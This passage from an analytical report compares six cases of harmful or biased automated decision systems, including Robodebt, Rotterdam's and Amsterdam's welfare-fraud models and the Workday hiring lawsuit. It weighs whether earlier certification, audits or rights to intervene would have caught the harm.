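Four days after publication, the trade union federation FNV and a civil-rights coalition wrote to the city council (2021). They asked it to stop profiling residents until it was clear whether and how the city could do so lawfully. They also wanted the city to help recipients with their paperwork instead of scoring them for fraud.

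The city put the model on hold in mid-2021. According to the entry *Re-examining benefit recipients* in the government's Algorithm Register, the algorithm has not been used since the beginning of 2022, so some use may have continued until then. In July 2021 the city also published a plan for governing risky algorithms, which provided for an algorithm expert and an advisory board.

After the city had stopped using the model, Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained it and tested how it scored different people. They reported in 2023 that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. The audit office had already identified a risk of bias from the way the city built and controlled the model, and the city acted on that warning before the journalists tested how the model behaved.

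The audit office later returned at the city council's request. Its second report was considerably milder than the first, according to Gemeente.nu, a news site for Dutch municipalities. Of the six cases, this one comes closest to a repeated audit by a body that the audited department did not choose.

### Amsterdam's trial run

Amsterdam wanted to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Its Smart Check model assessed new welfare applications and flagged some for further investigation. According to the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, the model used 15 data points, and an employee checked each flag.

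The developers tested for bias before using the model on live applications. According to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, an early version unfairly targeted migrants and men. The developers adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data to correct this.

The city also consulted the Participatieraad, a council of citizens that advises it on work and income and includes people on welfare. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) says that the council gave valuable input on the design and use of the algorithm. But the council also criticized the whole idea, and its members worried that the model would discriminate. The council had no veto, so the city could take its advice on design and still proceed.

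From April to July 2023, the city tried the model on real applications. This time it unfairly targeted Dutch nationals and women, the reverse of its earlier bias. Three months may have brought in too few applications to measure a modest gap reliably, so chance could explain part of the reversal. Even so, the city had no good evidence from the pilot that its correction had worked.

An investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, found that the city's own pilot had shown the system was not fair or effective enough. The alderman responsible decided to end the project. Two parties on the council asked for a technical session on how the model worked and what the evaluation had found. On 17 April 2024, the council members agreed to stop the project, according to Openresearch.amsterdam.

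Amsterdam had said in advance that it would use the pilot to decide whether the new method was better for residents, so it could stop without a lawsuit or a scandal. The city also gave journalists several versions of the model and data on its results, which let outsiders examine the failure.

What the consultation achieved is less clear. According to the city, citizens played a crucial part in developing the model, but the project ended because of the pilot's results. The citizens had questioned whether the city should build the system at all, while the developers were mainly asking how to build it fairly. An agency that consults people only about how to build a system fairly can record their participation without considering their main objection.

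Officials may also misjudge what people on benefits think. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* found that people who do not receive benefits overestimate how much recipients trust AI, even when paid for accurate guesses. Offering recipients a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly.

### The lawsuit over Workday's hiring software

Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023 after employers that used its screening tools, which are still on the market, rejected him more than 100 times. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim. When Workday objected that this could include hundreds of millions of people, Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", according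 to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join the AI bias suit against Workday, and more than 15,000 did. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California law to continue, because Workday has its headquarters there.

The claimants have since asked to represent much larger groups in claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. The age claim is a collective action, which covers only people who choose to join, while a class action can cover everyone in the defined group who does not opt out. Workday says the proposed classes could include millions of applicants.

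On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this request and asked the judge to break up the existing age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. The company says that employers make the hiring decisions and individually switch on and configure its features, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says the claimants' expert did not analyse age because the case records contained no age data.

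Workday's arguments also show how little applicants can find out. Workday said the claimants described applications to 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and to nearly 500 that had not. Applicants get the same rejection, or no answer, either way. If employers had been required to tell applicants which features they used, people could have known before joining the lawsuit whether they belonged in it.

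If Workday succeeds, the 15,000 people would have to pursue their age claims separately (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Few could afford to. If a statistical analysis of the software cost $200,000, for example, 15,000 people could split the bill for about $13 each. Someone suing alone would have to pay the whole amount to recover the value of one job they might not have got anyway.

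The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. By early December 2026, no court had decided whether the software discriminated, and no order required Workday to change or withdraw it.

### The six cases compared

In the table, the time to a halt runs from first use until the organisation stopped using the system or, in Michigan, stopped issuing findings that nobody had reviewed.

| Case | First use | First known warning | Who forced the change | Time to a halt | People affected | Remedy |
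|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | Late 2014, from government lawyers | A claimant with a test case | 4 years 4 months | About 433,000 | Refunds, A$112 million, then up to A$548.5 million |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | A jump in fraud findings after launch | State auditors and claimants | About 22 months | More than 20,000 confirmed false findings | Reversals, refunds and $20 million |
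| SyRI | 2014 | Objections from official advisers | A coalition of organisations and two individuals | More than 5 years | No public total | The court set aside the legislation |
| Rotterdam | 2017 | April 2021, from the audit office | The audit office | About 4 years | Roughly 30,000 recipients scored | The city withdrew the model and set new rules |
| Amsterdam | April 2023 | Bias tests and citizens' objections before the pilot | City officials, after the pilot | About 3 months | Applicants during the pilot | The city cancelled further use |
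| Workday | By September 2020, when the age claims start | The 2023 lawsuit | Nobody so far | No halt | Unknown; more than 15,000 joined | None so far |

### Would earlier checks have caught the harm?

Nobody can rerun these cases with a different law, so the judgments in this table are inferences from what people knew at the time.

| Case | Prior certification | Yearly audit | Earlier right to intervene |
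|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Probably, if an outsider did it | Probably, but a halt would have needed more power | Probably |
| MiDAS | Probably | Probably | Probably, if it delayed seizures |
| SyRI | Only if it covered the law itself | Doubtful | Yes for organisations, doubtful for individuals |
| Rotterdam | Probably | Probably | Doubtful |
| Amsterdam | No, because tests before the pilot missed the problem | The pilot found it sooner | Only if the citizens' council had a veto |
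| Workday | Unknown | Only with age data | Perhaps, if applicants received notice |

An outside assessor could have tested Robodebt by comparing a few hundred debts based on averaged income with people's payslips. The Allens Hub (2023), a group of technology-law researchers, told the Royal Commission that the government could have avoided the harm by applying the criteria for trustworthy automated systems in the group's submission. But a self-assessment would probably have failed, because the officials who would have completed it had misdescribed the scheme to Cabinet.

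A yearly audit of Robodebt would probably have found the fault too, but tribunal members and advocates had already identified it. The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017, almost three years before the scheme ended. An auditor who could only write a report might have had no more influence than the Ombudsman. A rule that suspended similar debts once a tribunal had rejected the method could have prevented much of the later harm.

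In Michigan, a trial on old claims with known answers would probably have exposed the errors before launch. A first yearly audit in October 2014 could have ended the automatic findings about ten months sooner. The best protection for claimants would have been a rule barring the state from taking money until an employee had checked the finding. That rule would have worked even if nobody had discovered the overall error rate.

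An audit of whether SyRI followed its own legislation might have found nothing wrong, because the court objected to the legislation itself. The official advisers had objected early, but their advice did not bind the government. A right to contest SyRI's results would not have helped many individuals because the system was too secret, but an earlier lawsuit by organisations might have ended it sooner.

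In 2017, an assessor could have found warning signs in the list of inputs to Rotterdam's model. An audit in 2018 might have led the city to stop using the model about three years earlier than it did. Appeals would have been less useful because the model selected people for investigation but did not stop their benefits. Someone investigated without good reason might keep their payments and have nothing to appeal.

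Of these cases, Amsterdam gives the strongest reason to check a model in actual use. Its developers looked for bias, found it and tried to correct it, but the pilot still produced unfair results. A certificate based on the pre-pilot tests could have given false reassurance. A first audit a year after full release would have come too late for many applicants, so a short trial with a decision at the end was better than either.

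The answer for Workday depends on facts the court has not established. A yearly audit like New York's would not settle the 15,000 people's claims, because it leaves out age. An audit that included applicants' ages and compared results with each feature on and off would have produced much better evidence, whichever side it supported.

These six cases are also a biased sample. They are well known because somebody exposed a problem, and in most of them the problem was large or lasted a long time. Suppose 50 harmful systems are in use, audits quietly fix 40 of them, and the other ten become scandals. Someone who studies only the scandals will conclude that audits never work. The sample also leaves out harmful systems that nobody has noticed, whose victims may be poorer, more scattered or less likely to know a lawyer.

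Comparing averages with payslips is also easier to propose now that everyone knows averaging was the fault. An auditor in 2015 would have had many other things to check. Amsterdam's developers chose their bias tests without hindsight, and they did not foresee which groups the model would treat unfairly in the pilot.
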